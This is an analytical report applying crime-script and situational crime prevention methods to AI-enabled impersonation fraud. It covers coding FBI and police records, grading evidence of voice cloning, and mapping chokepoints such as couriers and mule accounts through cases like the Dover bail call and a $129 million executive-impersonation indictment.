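# Finding human and physical chokepoints in AI-enabled impersonation fraud

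## The question and the terms it uses

Impersonation fraud is fraud in which the offender poses as a person or body the victim trusts, such as a relative, an executive, a bank or an official. The method is much older than AI, but software can now copy a particular person's voice or face from a recording, so the offender may no longer need to be a good actor. AI developers can try to keep offenders from using their tools, and banks, police and telephone companies can try to keep offenders from getting the money. If an offender can clone a voice cheaply, does restricting the cloning prevent more harm than making the money hard to collect?

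A case from July 2025 illustrates both halves of the question. FOX 13 News, in *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, reported that a woman in Dover, Florida, answered the phone and heard what she took to be her daughter crying. The caller said she had been texting while driving and had been in a car accident involving a pregnant woman. A man then took over the call, said he was a public defender and asked for $15,000 in bail. The mother withdrew the money from her bank and handed it to a "legal courier" who came to her home. She told the local station WFLA that nobody could have convinced her it was someone else. The claim that the voice was cloned comes from the family, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that reprints WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025), describes the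 voice as "purportedly" cloned.

One argument for restricting voice cloning is that the cloned voice came first in the fraud. Without it the mother might have hung up, and a control on the voice tool would have protected her however the offender planned to collect the money. The argument for targeting the collection of money is that callers told the relative-in-jail story long before voice cloning existed, with little more than a bad phone line and some sobbing. An offender who loses one voice tool may find another or manage without one, but nobody in the Dover case gets paid unless someone picks up the cash. Both arguments depend on how easily the offender can replace what he has lost, which is hard to judge without a detailed account of how such frauds work.

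### What AI adds

Voice cloning software uses recordings of a person to produce new speech in that person's voice. An offender can use it to pose as a crying daughter or a chief executive on the telephone. Synthetic video imitates a person's face, which lets an offender appear on a video call as somebody else. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can draft the first message, keep up a correspondence in the victim's language and suggest a story that fits what the offender knows about the victim.

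Language models can therefore help an offender well before anyone makes a phone call. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) tests for this help over the whole course of a fraud, using nine scenarios that pair each of three kinds of scam with each of three types of offender. One of the scams is the CEO scam, in which the offender impersonates an executive to get an employee to transfer funds or give up sensitive information.

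*CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) reports the American indictment of three men who were still awaiting extradition in November 2026. Prosecutors accuse them of using AI to imitate the voices and images of real executives between 2024 and 2026, and of taking about $129 million from companies with the help of others. According to the prosecutors, the callers told lower-level employees that they needed help with a confidential transaction, and the employees sent the payments to bank accounts that the accused controlled. Even with AI imitation, the alleged scheme still needed an employee to approve the payment and an account to receive it.

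Nobody knows precisely how much AI adds to the total harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes cases in which scammers impersonated executives and loved ones. It finds that reported incidents are rising, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity are limited.

### The crime script

The method for analyzing such a fraud comes from situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that tries to reduce opportunities for crime rather than change offenders' character. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, defines it as measures that address a highly specific form of crime, change the immediate environment in a systematic and lasting way, and make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable. In one of his examples, bus operators in New York and 18 other cities introduced exact fares and on-board safes in the late 1960s. This left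 robbers with little cash to take, and bus robberies fell dramatically without anyone having to identify or reform the robbers.

Measures of this kind depend on knowing how offenders carry out the crime. *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, a 1994 paper by Derek Cornish of the London School of Economics, proposed organising that knowledge as a script. Cornish borrowed the idea from cognitive science, where Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had used it to explain how people understand everyday routines. In their favourite example, a restaurant diner knows without thinking to enter, wait for a seat, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay and leave. Cornish argued that crimes have the same kind of structure, with earlier steps making later ones possible, and that even crimes that look impulsive often follow a practised routine. A crime script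 is a step-by-step account of that routine, from preparation to enjoying the proceeds.

The restaurant script has variants, such as the fast-food restaurant, where customers pay before they eat. Cornish called such variants "tracks", a term he kept from the cognitive scientists. Executive impersonation paid by bank transfer is one track of impersonation fraud, and the false bail call paid in cash is another. He wanted analysts to start from specific instances at this level and be slow to generalise, because a measure designed for "fraud" or "car theft" in general may not fit any actual version of the crime. For example, joyriders and thieves who export cars want different cars and do different things with them afterwards.

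*Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, Leclerc and Morgenthaler's review for the Australian Institute of Criminology, illustrates the method with a suburban burglary in ten steps. The burglar prepares by listening for tips, getting a van, tools and perhaps a partner, and choosing a general area. He drives into the housing development (entering the setting) and cruises around without attracting notice (the precondition). He scans the houses for signs of goods, occupants and onlookers (target selection), then approaches one to see whether he can get in. He breaks in, searches the house and takes the goods. He then loads the van and drives off, still looking like someone with a reason to be there, and leaves the development. A further script may cover how he stores, disguises and sells what he took.

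Written out like this, the burglary could be prevented at many more points than the lock on the front door. In their example, Leclerc and Morgenthaler choose target selection and completion as the two steps to disrupt, but they note that any step could be disrupted if a measure exists for it. They say one step may be preferable to another because the offender has only one way to complete it or because the crime depends on it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing has turned Cornish's car-theft script into a table that lists a preventive measure for each step. The table pairs an immobiliser with starting the car, an attendant or exit barrier with leaving the car park, and surveillance of dumping sites with abandoning the vehicle.

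Every step is a possible point of intervention, but a measure at any given step may not work. Leclerc and Morgenthaler found 19 script studies of internet-facilitated fraud and related crimes, but many covered only a few stages, and very few examined measures to investigate, detect or prevent the crime. The scripts still suggest where measures might apply, because offenders in several types of fraud had to communicate with the victim, recruit outsiders to help, and use other people's accounts to move the money. AI most directly affects communication with the victim.

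The theory behind scripts has drawn criticism too. In *Rewriting the Script*, Ekblom and Gill (2015) consider the foundation that Cornish took from cognitive science rather unclear and too narrow for the research now based on it. This probably matters less for prevention than for psychology. Cornish offered the script as a metaphor and did not claim that offenders think in such lists. To find where a fraud can fail, an analyst needs the correct sequence of events, whatever the offender was thinking. The method remains in use. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested whether AI warnings help people during a simulated call, using a five-stage script drawn from real voice-phishing cases in which the caller invokes a prosecutors' office and falsely implicates the listener in a crime.

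### Chokepoints and the other working terms

Cornish also used scripts to examine how offenders adapt. His example was "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale, which has at least five scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If a gang has two ways of doing each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible routes through the crime, though not all of them will work in practice. Blocking one way of disguising a car still leaves 16 routes, but blocking both leaves none, however many options remain in the other four scenes. A step with few substitutes is therefore a much better target for prevention than a step with many, which is the idea behind a chokepoint.

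| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | A step that most versions of the crime must pass through and that offenders cannot easily replace | If nearly every version of a bank-transfer fraud needs a receiving account in someone else's name, and such accounts are scarce, getting one is a chokepoint |
| Money mule | A person whose account or identity serves, with or without their knowledge, to receive and pass on stolen money | A student lets a stranger use his bank card for a commission |
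| Courier | A person who collects cash, gold or bank cards from the victim in person | The "legal courier" at the door in Dover |
| Cash-out | Turning stolen funds into money or goods the offenders can use without losing them to a freeze | A gang buys a car from a mule's account and resells it for cash |
| Authorised push payment (APP) fraud | Fraud in which the offender deceives the victim into making the transfer | An employee wires company money on the orders of a false chief executive |
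| Displacement | The offenders' move to another method, payment route, target or place when something blocks the first | A bank holds a suspicious transfer, and the caller asks for cash instead |
| Model-level safeguard | A measure by an AI developer or provider that stops or detects misuse of its system | A voice-cloning service requires proof that the speaker has agreed to the copy |

In APP fraud, "authorised" means that the account holder gave the payment instruction, whether or not they understood what they were paying for. A thief who steals a password and empties the account himself commits a different kind of fraud. It leaves the bank different clues, because in APP fraud the genuine customer makes the payment.

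Mules make offenders harder to trace. Leclerc and Morgenthaler point out that without mule accounts the money would have to go straight to the offenders, with a high risk that the bank or the police would identify them. Couriers can play a similar role for cash, even without knowing that they are part of a fraud. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in *AG Moody Announces Arrest of Six Fraudsters for Stealing Nearly $250,000*, described a group that allegedly told older people their grandchildren were in jail, had them box up the bail money, and booked unwitting ride-share drivers to take the box to a meeting place.

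Blocking a single step in a crime can reduce the total even if some offenders find a way round it. The standard objection to such measures is this displacement. When exact fares cut robberies on New York's buses, for example, robberies in the subway rose. But Clarke cites a 1994 review of 55 studies in which 22 found no displacement and none found that all the crime had moved. His most striking case is West Germany, where motorcycle thefts fell by more than 100,000 between 1980 and 1986 as police enforced the helmet law more strictly, which made a thief without a helmet conspicuous. Car thefts rose by only a few thousand in that period, and bicycle thefts fell overall. A bicycle was a poor substitute for a motorcycle, and a car was probably harder to steal.

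Those results may not apply directly to organised fraud, because many of the studies concern opportunists, who may give up when a crime becomes awkward. A fraud group that has already paid for callers and accounts has more reason to look for another route, and Clarke himself expects offenders to test new defences where the stakes are high. The older work is still useful for showing that displacement depends on how good the alternatives are, which an analyst can investigate for each track.

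### Human, physical and financial steps

In Cornish's account, every script needs a cast, props and locations. For fraud, it helps to sort these needs by what could stop each step. A step is human if a person must act or decide, as when an employee approves a transfer. It is physical if something or someone must be in a particular place, as when a courier comes to a house. It is financial if it needs an account or a payment system, as when a mule's bank accepts an incoming payment.

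A single step can be financial, human and physical at once. The payment in Dover, taken as one step, was financial because the money came out of a bank account, human because the mother had to agree to withdraw it and give it away, and physical because someone had to come to her door. Each label identifies different people who might have intervened. Her bank could have questioned the withdrawal, a relative could have talked her out of it, and police could have met the courier. Dividing the step into a withdrawal and a collection shows more clearly who could have acted when. In the corporate frauds in the 2026 indictment, the payment was human and financial because an employee had to send it and an account had to receive it, but nobody had to visit the victim.

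A human step does not require a willing accomplice, or even an offender. Victims carry out some of these steps, and so did the ride-share drivers. A step's label can also change. Imitating a sobbing daughter used to require a person who could act the part, but with a cloned voice, software does much of that work. An analyst therefore has to check whether each step still needs a person, a place or an account, and check again as the tools change.

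The analyst begins by collecting cases, because a script written without them would reflect only the analyst's assumptions. The analyst then writes the script from these cases, one track at a time, and classifies each step as human, physical, financial or a mixture. Next, the analyst ranks the steps by how much the fraud depends on them and how hard they are to replace, and finds out what interventions at the promising ones have achieved, including where the offenders went afterwards. The comparison with model-level safeguards comes last, because it is fair only if both kinds of measure are assessed against the same frauds.

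## Collecting and coding the case records

No single record covers an impersonation fraud from the first call to the cash-out. The victim knows what the caller said, the bank knows which account received the payment, and the police may eventually learn who emptied that account. Each keeps records for their own purposes, so an analyst has to work out what a record counts before comparing it with another.

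### What each record can show

In the United States, people report internet crime to the FBI through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, covers 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre and Britain's Report Fraud, the successor to Action Fraud, also take reports directly from victims. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong publish regular statistics on the frauds people report to them. Bank trade bodies such as UK Finance collect figures from their members, and court filings contain prosecutors' accounts of particular schemes.

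| Record | Who supplies it | What it counts | AI field | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3 | Victims, or people acting for them | Complaints, each with one crime type | Yes, since 2025 | Unreported fraud, and most of what investigators learn later |
| Canadian and British reporting centres | Victims | Reports, by type of fraud | Not among the usual categories, though the victim's own account may mention AI | Unreported fraud, and most steps after the payment |
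| Singapore and Hong Kong police statistics | Victims who go to the police | Reported cases and losses | Not in the main breakdowns | Details of individual cases |
| Bank industry returns | Banks | Cases, payments, and money lost or returned | Not among the usual categories | What the caller said, and cash that the victim handed over |
| Court filings | Prosecutors, later the court | Defendants and schemes | Only if prosecutors mention it | Frauds that nobody solved |

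The Dover case would look different in each of these sources. A complaint to IC3 would contain the story of the crash and, if the mother mentioned it, the cloned voice. A bank return on authorised push payments would probably leave the case out, because she withdrew cash instead of transferring it to another account. A court filing would exist only if somebody had caught the courier or the callers.

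Of these sources, IC3 complaints contain the most detail on how the offender approached the victim, but the published categories hide much of it. According to the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025), IC3's analysts assign each complaint a crime type based on what the complainant wrote, since the form does not ask people to name the crime. The list of types changes slightly from year to year and has no apparent underlying structure. No type covers impersonation as a whole. Fake executives mostly fall under business email compromise (fraud against firms that make regular transfers), fake officials under government impersonation, and fake technicians under tech support. False bail calls fall under "confidence/romance", along with online dating fraud.

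The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 16,821 scam cases and S$410.6 million in losses for the first half of 2026. Some of its figures describe individual steps of a fraud. For example, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of reported scams, and phone calls were the contact method in only 9.7%.

The brief reports that the police "recovered" more than S$97.7 million, meaning that they froze it in the accounts and wallets of scammers or mules. According to a footnote, "recovered" does not mean returned to victims, so the analyst needs to read the footnotes as well as the main text. The police and their partners also kept victims from sending at least S$127.1 million. A case file needs separate fields for frozen funds, averted losses and returned money. Adding the two Singapore figures would mix money that offenders had already taken with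 money that never left the victims.

American police forces also send the FBI records of individual incidents through a system separate from IC3. About a third of law enforcement agencies submitted nothing to it in 2022, and its records of computer use are unreliable. The National Academies found that police entered "cyberspace" as the location of 6,305 impersonation offences that year and recorded that the offender was suspected of using computer equipment in 3,833, but only 1,427 offences had both marks. Police would probably be no more consistent in filling in an optional box for AI.

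### The FBI's first AI count

In its figures for 2025, IC3 introduced an AI tag for complaints that mention AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses. These are 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Without an earlier count for comparison, these figures cannot show whether AI-enabled fraud is growing.

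The total is also a poor measure of impersonation, because $632 million of the $893 million comes from investment fraud. The table below uses the FBI's figures, with the percentages calculated from them.

| Crime type | All complaints | AI-tagged complaints | Share of complaints | AI-tagged losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | 7.3% |
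| Employment | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Confidence/romance | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Tech/customer support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3m | 4.3% |

The four types closest to impersonation fraud (confidence/romance, tech support, government impersonation and business email compromise) account for $75.8 million in AI-tagged losses, about 1.1% of all losses from those types. Some investment fraud also involves impersonation. The FBI describes fake videos of celebrities and chief executives endorsing investments, but the published tables do not separate those cases from the rest.

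Investment fraud also distorts the average loss, and can make it look as if AI roughly doubles what an offender can take. The average is about $39,900 for AI-tagged complaints and $20,700 for all complaints. Without investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100.

The AI-tagged complaints in the FBI's table by crime type add up to 13,496, which is 8,868 fewer than the stated total of 22,364. Their losses add up to $798.6 million, which is $94.8 million less than the stated total. Neither the AI section nor the appendices explains the difference. Overlapping categories cannot be the cause, because each complaint has only one crime type, and overlap would make the sum too high. The gap is harder to understand because, under the FBI's rules, IC3 can apply the AI tag only after someone has selected a crime type.

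The general table has a similar gap. Its crime types add up to 768,452 complaints, about 76% of the stated total. State figures suggest a partial explanation. For Alabama in 2025, IC3 lists 1,128 complaints, about 11% of the state's total, under "No Lead Value", a class absent from the national tables. In a separate breakdown of the state's cryptocurrency complaints, IC3 puts 86 in the same class, so a complaint can have a tag and still lack a usable crime type. This class may account for some of the missing AI complaints, but it cannot account for the missing $94.8 million because its recorded losses are zero.

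An analyst should therefore quote 22,364 as the total and treat the figures by crime type as incomplete. Counts for combinations of tags need the same caution, because the FBI gives the number of complaints tagged with both AI and cryptocurrency as 7,623 in one table and 8,712 in another.

### Why the AI tag is wrong in both directions

Victims may not realize that the offender used AI. An employee who receives a fluent email from a false supplier cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote it, and someone who believes a cloned voice may later assume that the caller was a good mimic. This is probably one reason the tag is rare in business email compromise, where much of the deception is in writing.

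Victims can also report AI that the offender did not use. Scammers made false bail calls before voice cloning existed, but a victim who has read about cloned voices may sincerely believe they heard one. The FBI applies the tag when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so it would cover someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading robot" even if the offender used no AI. Such cases might make up a good part of the investment total, but the published figures cannot show how many there are.

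A little algebra shows how much these errors matter. Let *t* be the true share of complaints in which the offender used AI, *s* the chance that such a complaint gets the tag, and *f* the chance that any other complaint gets it. The tagged share *p* is then

*p* = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*), which rearranges to *t* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

IC3's overall figure for *p* is 2.2%. Suppose a quarter of the complaints that involved AI get the tag (*s* = 0.25). If no other complaint gets it, the true share is 8.9%. If 2% of the other complaints get it too, the true share is only 0.9%. These rates are invented but not absurd, and they put the true share anywhere from less than half the published figure to four times as high. False tags have a large effect because most complaints do not involve AI, so even a small error rate among them produces many tags. This uncertainty matters to anyone using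 the AI share as an upper limit on the amount of fraud that safeguards in AI tools could prevent.

The FBI draws a stronger conclusion than its data support. It says the gap between AI-tagged investment losses ($632 million) and all investment losses (more than $8 billion) demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap would be just as large if offenders had used no AI in any of the untagged cases.

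Scaling up the count does not remove the error. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises a Consumer Federation of America estimate that the true cost of online crime is more than seven times the losses reported to the FBI. The estimate for AI-enabled fraud is $6.3 billion, also about seven times the FBI's figure. Such a multiplier may correct for people who never report, but it also multiplies every wrong tag by seven and does not correct for victims who reported the fraud without recognising the AI.

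### Coding a case

Published totals cannot show which steps a fraud depended on, so the analyst needs individual cases, coded consistently. The best unit for a case is one attempt to defraud one victim, including attempts that failed. A single complaint may describe several payments by the same victim, and a single court filing may cover dozens of victims. The 2026 indictment over executive impersonation, for example, covers frauds against a number of companies. Coding each company as a separate case lets the analyst record which attempts reached a payment, and avoids giving the whole scheme the same weight as a single fraudulent phone call.

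Each case then needs a field for every step:

- whom the offender impersonated, how the first contact took place and what story the offender told
- what the victim did, and how the money left the victim
- who or what received the money, and how it moved on
- how the offenders cashed out
- where the fraud failed, if it did, and who or what stopped it

The next fields record the money lost, frozen, averted and returned, with the date and source of each entry. Every field needs separate codes for "no" and "unknown". When a complaint does not mention a money mule, it is usually because the victim never saw one. If the coder enters "no", the data will show a fraud that worked without a mule, and whether a fraud needs a mule is the kind of question the analyst is trying to answer.

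Recording each step of a fraud can reveal patterns that an analyst could miss by recording only the type of fraud and whether AI was used. In a short passage on current trends, the FBI describes "gold courier scams", in which someone collects cash or precious metals from victims of tech support and government impersonation fraud. It attributes about 725 complaints and $311.8 million in losses to these scams in 2025, or roughly $430,000 per complaint. The total is more than the $261 million in AI-tagged losses from everything other than investment fraud. The comparison is rough because the same complaint could be in both groups and victims notice a courier at the door more easily than they notice AI.

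The AI field should record the quality of the evidence as well as the claim. Three grades are enough for most purposes:

- **Grade A:** investigators recovered the tool, its logs or the generated file, or an examiner analysed a recording and found it to be synthetic.
- **Grade B:** police or prosecutors state that the offender used AI but do not publish the evidence.
- **Grade C:** the victim or the victim's family believes that the offender used AI.

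A case gets no grade if nobody mentions AI or if AI is mentioned only as the supposed product, such as the trading robot. The coder also notes which step of the fraud used AI, since a cloned voice and a machine-written email call for different measures. A police statement may only repeat what the victim told the officer, and if it clearly does, the case belongs in grade C instead of grade B. Even grade A is uncertain when it depends on a recording alone, because an examiner can mistake a compressed or noisy call for synthetic speech.

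### Practising on a cloned voice

*Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) describes a case that is harder to grade than its headline suggests. In October 2026, scammers used a picture of Steve Moser of the sheriff's office in Osceola County, Florida, and left a county resident a voicemail in what seemed to be his voice. Sheriff Chris Blackmon told the local station News6, "They cloned his voice."

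This case is grade B. An official states that the scammers used AI, but the article mentions no analysis of the voicemail and no recovered tool. The case could move up to grade A if an examiner compared the recorded message with Moser's real voice and found signs of synthesis. A resemblance alone would not be enough, since a human mimic could also produce one.

The details need checking too. Cole calls Moser the sheriff but quotes Blackmon under the same title, and the web address of the News6 story refers to a sheriff's captain. Until the coder has seen the original story, the safe entry is "officer of the sheriff's office". Cole also mentions similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania in the same week. Those reports do not explicitly mention voice cloning, although the scammers sometimes had voices and tones like those of local officers. Those cases get no grade, because grade C would record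 the coder's own suspicion.

Here is how the case would look beside the one from Dover:

| Field | Dover, July 2025 | Osceola County, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person impersonated | The victim's daughter, then a public defender | An officer of the sheriff's office |
| First contact | Phone call | Voicemail |
| Story | A car crash and bail | An arrest warrant |
| Victim's action | Withdrew cash | Unknown |
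| How the money left | Courier at the door | Unknown |
| Onward movement and cash-out | Unknown | Unknown |
| Loss | $15,000 | Unknown |
| AI evidence | Grade C, first contact | Grade B, first contact |

The Osceola case has better evidence of AI but almost no information about the money. News reports about AI fraud often have this weakness because reporters find the cloned voice more newsworthy than the payment. An analyst who collected cases only from such reports would learn very little about chokepoints.

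### Checking that two coders agree

Some of these decisions require judgement, so two people should code the same cases separately and compare the results. They would sometimes agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement that corrects for this.

Suppose two coders read the same 100 cases. The first marks AI in 30 and the second in 35, and they agree on 85. Then both mark AI in 25 cases, neither does in 60, only the first does in 5, and only the second does in 10.

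If the coders had made their marks at random, at the same rates, both would have marked AI in 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5% of cases and neither would have done so in 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 56%. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.29 / 0.44 ≈ 0.66

Researchers often treat values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial agreement. But with only 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.82. The coders also disagreed on 15 of the 40 cases in which at least one of them saw AI. They should go through those 15 together, find out which instruction they read differently, rewrite it and test it on new cases.

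The correction matters most when AI is rare, as it is in IC3's data. If two coders each mark AI in 2 cases out of 100 and overlap on only one, they agree on 98% of cases, but kappa is only 0.49. Two people who almost always answer "no" will agree on nearly everything by chance. A high kappa does not prove that the coding is correct, because both coders may faithfully record a victim's mistaken belief, so the evidence grade is still necessary.

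### Mistakes in assembling the cases

The same fraud can enter a collection more than once. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, runs a complaint database that includes reports from IC3 and other bodies, as the National Academies explain. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, gives the commission's figure for investment scam losses in 2025 as $7.9 billion, and the FBI's figure is $8.6 billion. Adding them to get $16.5 billion would count many victims twice. A single case can also appear in a complaint, a news story and an indictment. Matching records by date, place, amount and story catches most of these duplicates.

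A single large case can also distort a total. Losses to social media impersonation in Singapore rose by 71.3% in the first half of 2026, to S$3.9 million, but the Singapore Police Force attributes the increase to one victim, who lost about S$2.1 million in cryptocurrency. Reporting the median along with the total makes the distortion visible.

Relying on solved cases is more dangerous for this kind of analysis because it can produce a false chokepoint. Police can arrest a courier who comes to a victim's house much more easily than a caller in another country, so couriers and local mules are likely to be overrepresented in court files. An analyst who used only those files might conclude that nearly every fraud needs a courier, when police are just more likely to solve the frauds that use one. Grade A evidence of AI has a similar bias because it often depends on a seized device. The analyst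 should code solved and unsolved cases separately and check whether the same steps appear in both.

Court filings and official announcements also contain claims not yet tested at trial. The Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* reports charges against two Chinese nationals, the restraint of $700 million in cryptocurrency and the seizure of 503 scam websites. The seizures had already happened, but the charges were still allegations. Each entry based on a prosecution needs a legal status, such as charged, convicted or acquitted, which the analyst updates when the case ends. The restrained cryptocurrency belongs in the field for frozen funds because victims had not yet got it back.

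## Writing the fraud down as a sequence of steps

A coded case has a field for each step, but a script must also put the steps in order and fit more than one case. The analyst starts with a single narrative and writes each act on its own line, recording who acted, what they did, what they needed and what trace they left. The analyst then sorts the lines by when things happened, because reporters often open with the most striking moment.

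A failed fraud from October 2024 is short enough to show the method. Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, and Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, both take it from the American indictment over executive impersonation. An employee at a New York investment bank received a message about a confidential deal, apparently from the chief executive. It came with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to contact. The employee authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million, and then the bank's operations department stopped it. As a list of acts, the story looks like this:

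1. An impostor writes to the employee in the chief executive's name, using an electronic signature service. The message and the service's records remain.
2. An impostor plays the lawyer, using a phone or email account. Call or message records remain.
3. The employee authorises the transfer. The bank's approval log remains.
4. The operations department stops the transfer. A note of the reason may remain, though Brinsa found none in the indictment.

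Somebody must also have prepared the account the employee sent the money to, but neither writer describes this step. The analyst adds it to the list and marks it as an inference.

Each line of the script needs a mark showing how its content is known. An act is "stated" if the record gives it as settled fact, such as an arrest, a guilty plea or a sentence. It is "alleged" if police or prosecutors accuse someone of it and no court has decided. It is "inferred" if the analyst supplied it from the rest of the story or from similar cases. Anything else is "unknown" and stays in the script as an empty row.

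### A general script

Once several cases exist as lists, the analyst looks for the sequence they share. Nine steps cover most impersonation fraud:

| Step | Who acts | What they need | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare identities and accounts | Organisers, mules, people who supply accounts | False or borrowed names, phone lines, bank accounts or collectors | Account-opening records, phone registrations |
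| Choose the target | Organisers or callers | Information about a person or company | Lists on seized devices, reports from people who did not pay |
| Make contact | Callers | A phone, email or messaging service | Call records, messages |
| Persuade | Callers, sometimes several in turn | A story, and a voice or face that fits it | Recordings, notes, the victim's memory |
| Instruct payment | A caller, the victim, the victim's bank | Account details or a meeting place | Written instructions, withdrawal and approval records |
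| Receive | An account holder or a courier | An account, or someone at the right place | Payment records, camera footage |
| Move | Mules and launderers | More accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, transport | Transfer records, travel records |
| Cash out | Launderers, buyers of goods | An exchange, a dealer or a cash machine | Identity checks, sales records |
| Close down | Organisers | Time before the victim finds out | Disconnected numbers, emptied accounts, false receipts |

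The steps do not always happen in the order the table lists them. A group may pick a target before it has an account, and a victim who pays once may get another call, which returns the script to the persuasion step.

Early steps also limit later ones. Leclerc and Morgenthaler reproduce Loggen and Leukfeldt's script of phishing (theft of bank details through false messages), which has two variants that differ before anyone contacts a victim. In one, the group prepares to steal bank cards, and in the other it recruits money mules. Both groups then contact victims and steal their personal information. Next, the first group withdraws cash with the victim's card, while the second gets a verification code and transfers the money to a mule. Both then resell goods and spend the proceeds. A group that has recruited only mules cannot easily switch to cards halfway through a call, so a diagram of the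 variants should show the preparation as well as the payment.

### Executive impersonation: the $129 million indictment

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed this indictment on 5 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) names the defendants as Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Police arrested them in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September. Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026) reports that Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges. Everything about how the scheme worked is an allegation, though the arrests are stated as fact.

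ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) dates the alleged fraud from July 2024 to February 2026. Brinsa reports that the callers typically targeted accounting employees who could approve a large wire transfer, and used the names of real lawyers at real firms. After a first message, they tried to get the employee onto a phone or video call, where they used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive sent the employee to the fake lawyer, who eventually said where to wire the money.

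More of the later steps are on record in this case than in most fraud cases. *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026) lists receiving accounts in nine countries, including the United States, Spain, Singapore and China. The group then allegedly converted the money to cryptocurrency and split it.

It is less clear whether the false lawyers used AI. Greig reports that they did, and prosecutors say so too in their opening summary, which WCBM's *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence* (2026) follows closely. But in their later step-by-step account, prosecutors mention AI only for the chief executive. They also say that Soall, who allegedly played most of the British lawyers, kept a handwritten script for the calls. The employee had probably never heard the real lawyer speak, so a good imitation would have added little. A careful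 coder would enter AI as alleged for both the chief executive and the lawyers, and note that the evidence for the lawyers is thinner.

The AI evidence for both voices is grade B. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that prosecutors do not name the tools. According to Brinsa, the indictment just calls the technology artificial intelligence. The press release calls it "super intelligence", but a coder cannot tell from that term what the callers used.

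News reports of one indictment can also differ on facts that matter to the script. Greig reports that Hazan, the alleged launderer, boasted of laundering $400 million since 1994. Edelson reports that Hazan claimed to have been in the business since 1994 and to have laundered more than $400 million in the past three years alone, which matches Bot Mutiny's summary of the official release. Edelson's version implies a far larger capacity to move money, but the claim is still only a boast that prosecutors attribute to a defendant, so the script should not treat it as a measured amount.

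The losses give a rough idea of how often the scheme failed. Prosecutors itemise six victims, who lost between $2.7 million and $11.6 million each and $31.9 million together, about a quarter of the alleged total. If the other victims lost as much on average ($5.3 million), there were about 24 in all. There may have been several times more if prosecutors picked out the larger losses. In the indictment, they accuse the group of targeting thousands of companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, so even a hundred successes would mean that most attempts failed. The failed transfer in New York is the only attempt in the coverage where we can see which step failed. The others could have ended with an unanswered email or a suspicious colleague, and knowing where they ended would help an analyst work out which steps are hard for offenders.

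### Relative impersonation: the Greek case

Enikos reported the Greek case on 18 September in *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026). Police in Nea Ionia, near Athens, arrested two people aged 23 and 25 who, they say, had just taken valuables worth €30,000 from a victim's home. The case file includes four others, three of whom the police have identified. Police believe the group had been active since at least early July.

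The police describe a division of labour that fits the general script well. Managers ran the group, "telephonists" found victims and told them the story, and "collectors" fetched the valuables. The two people under arrest were allegedly collectors who, like the couriers caught elsewhere, had to turn up in person.

According to the police, the group used AI to clone the voices of victims' relatives. Enikos also reports that callers posed as staff of the electricity network, mobile phone companies or firms installing fibre-optic cable. A cloned relative suggests a plea for urgent help like the one in Dover, but that is an inference. How a relative and a cable installer might fit into the same call is also a guess, and they may belong to different frauds by the same group. The AI evidence is grade B, and the place of the cloned voice in the sequence should stay "unknown" until the case file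 or a trial settles it.

The charges include aggravated theft as well as fraud. In a fraud the victim hands over the valuables, whereas a thief may only need to get through the door. A relative could interrupt the fraud by talking to the victim, but against theft it would help more if the victim checked the identity of the person outside.

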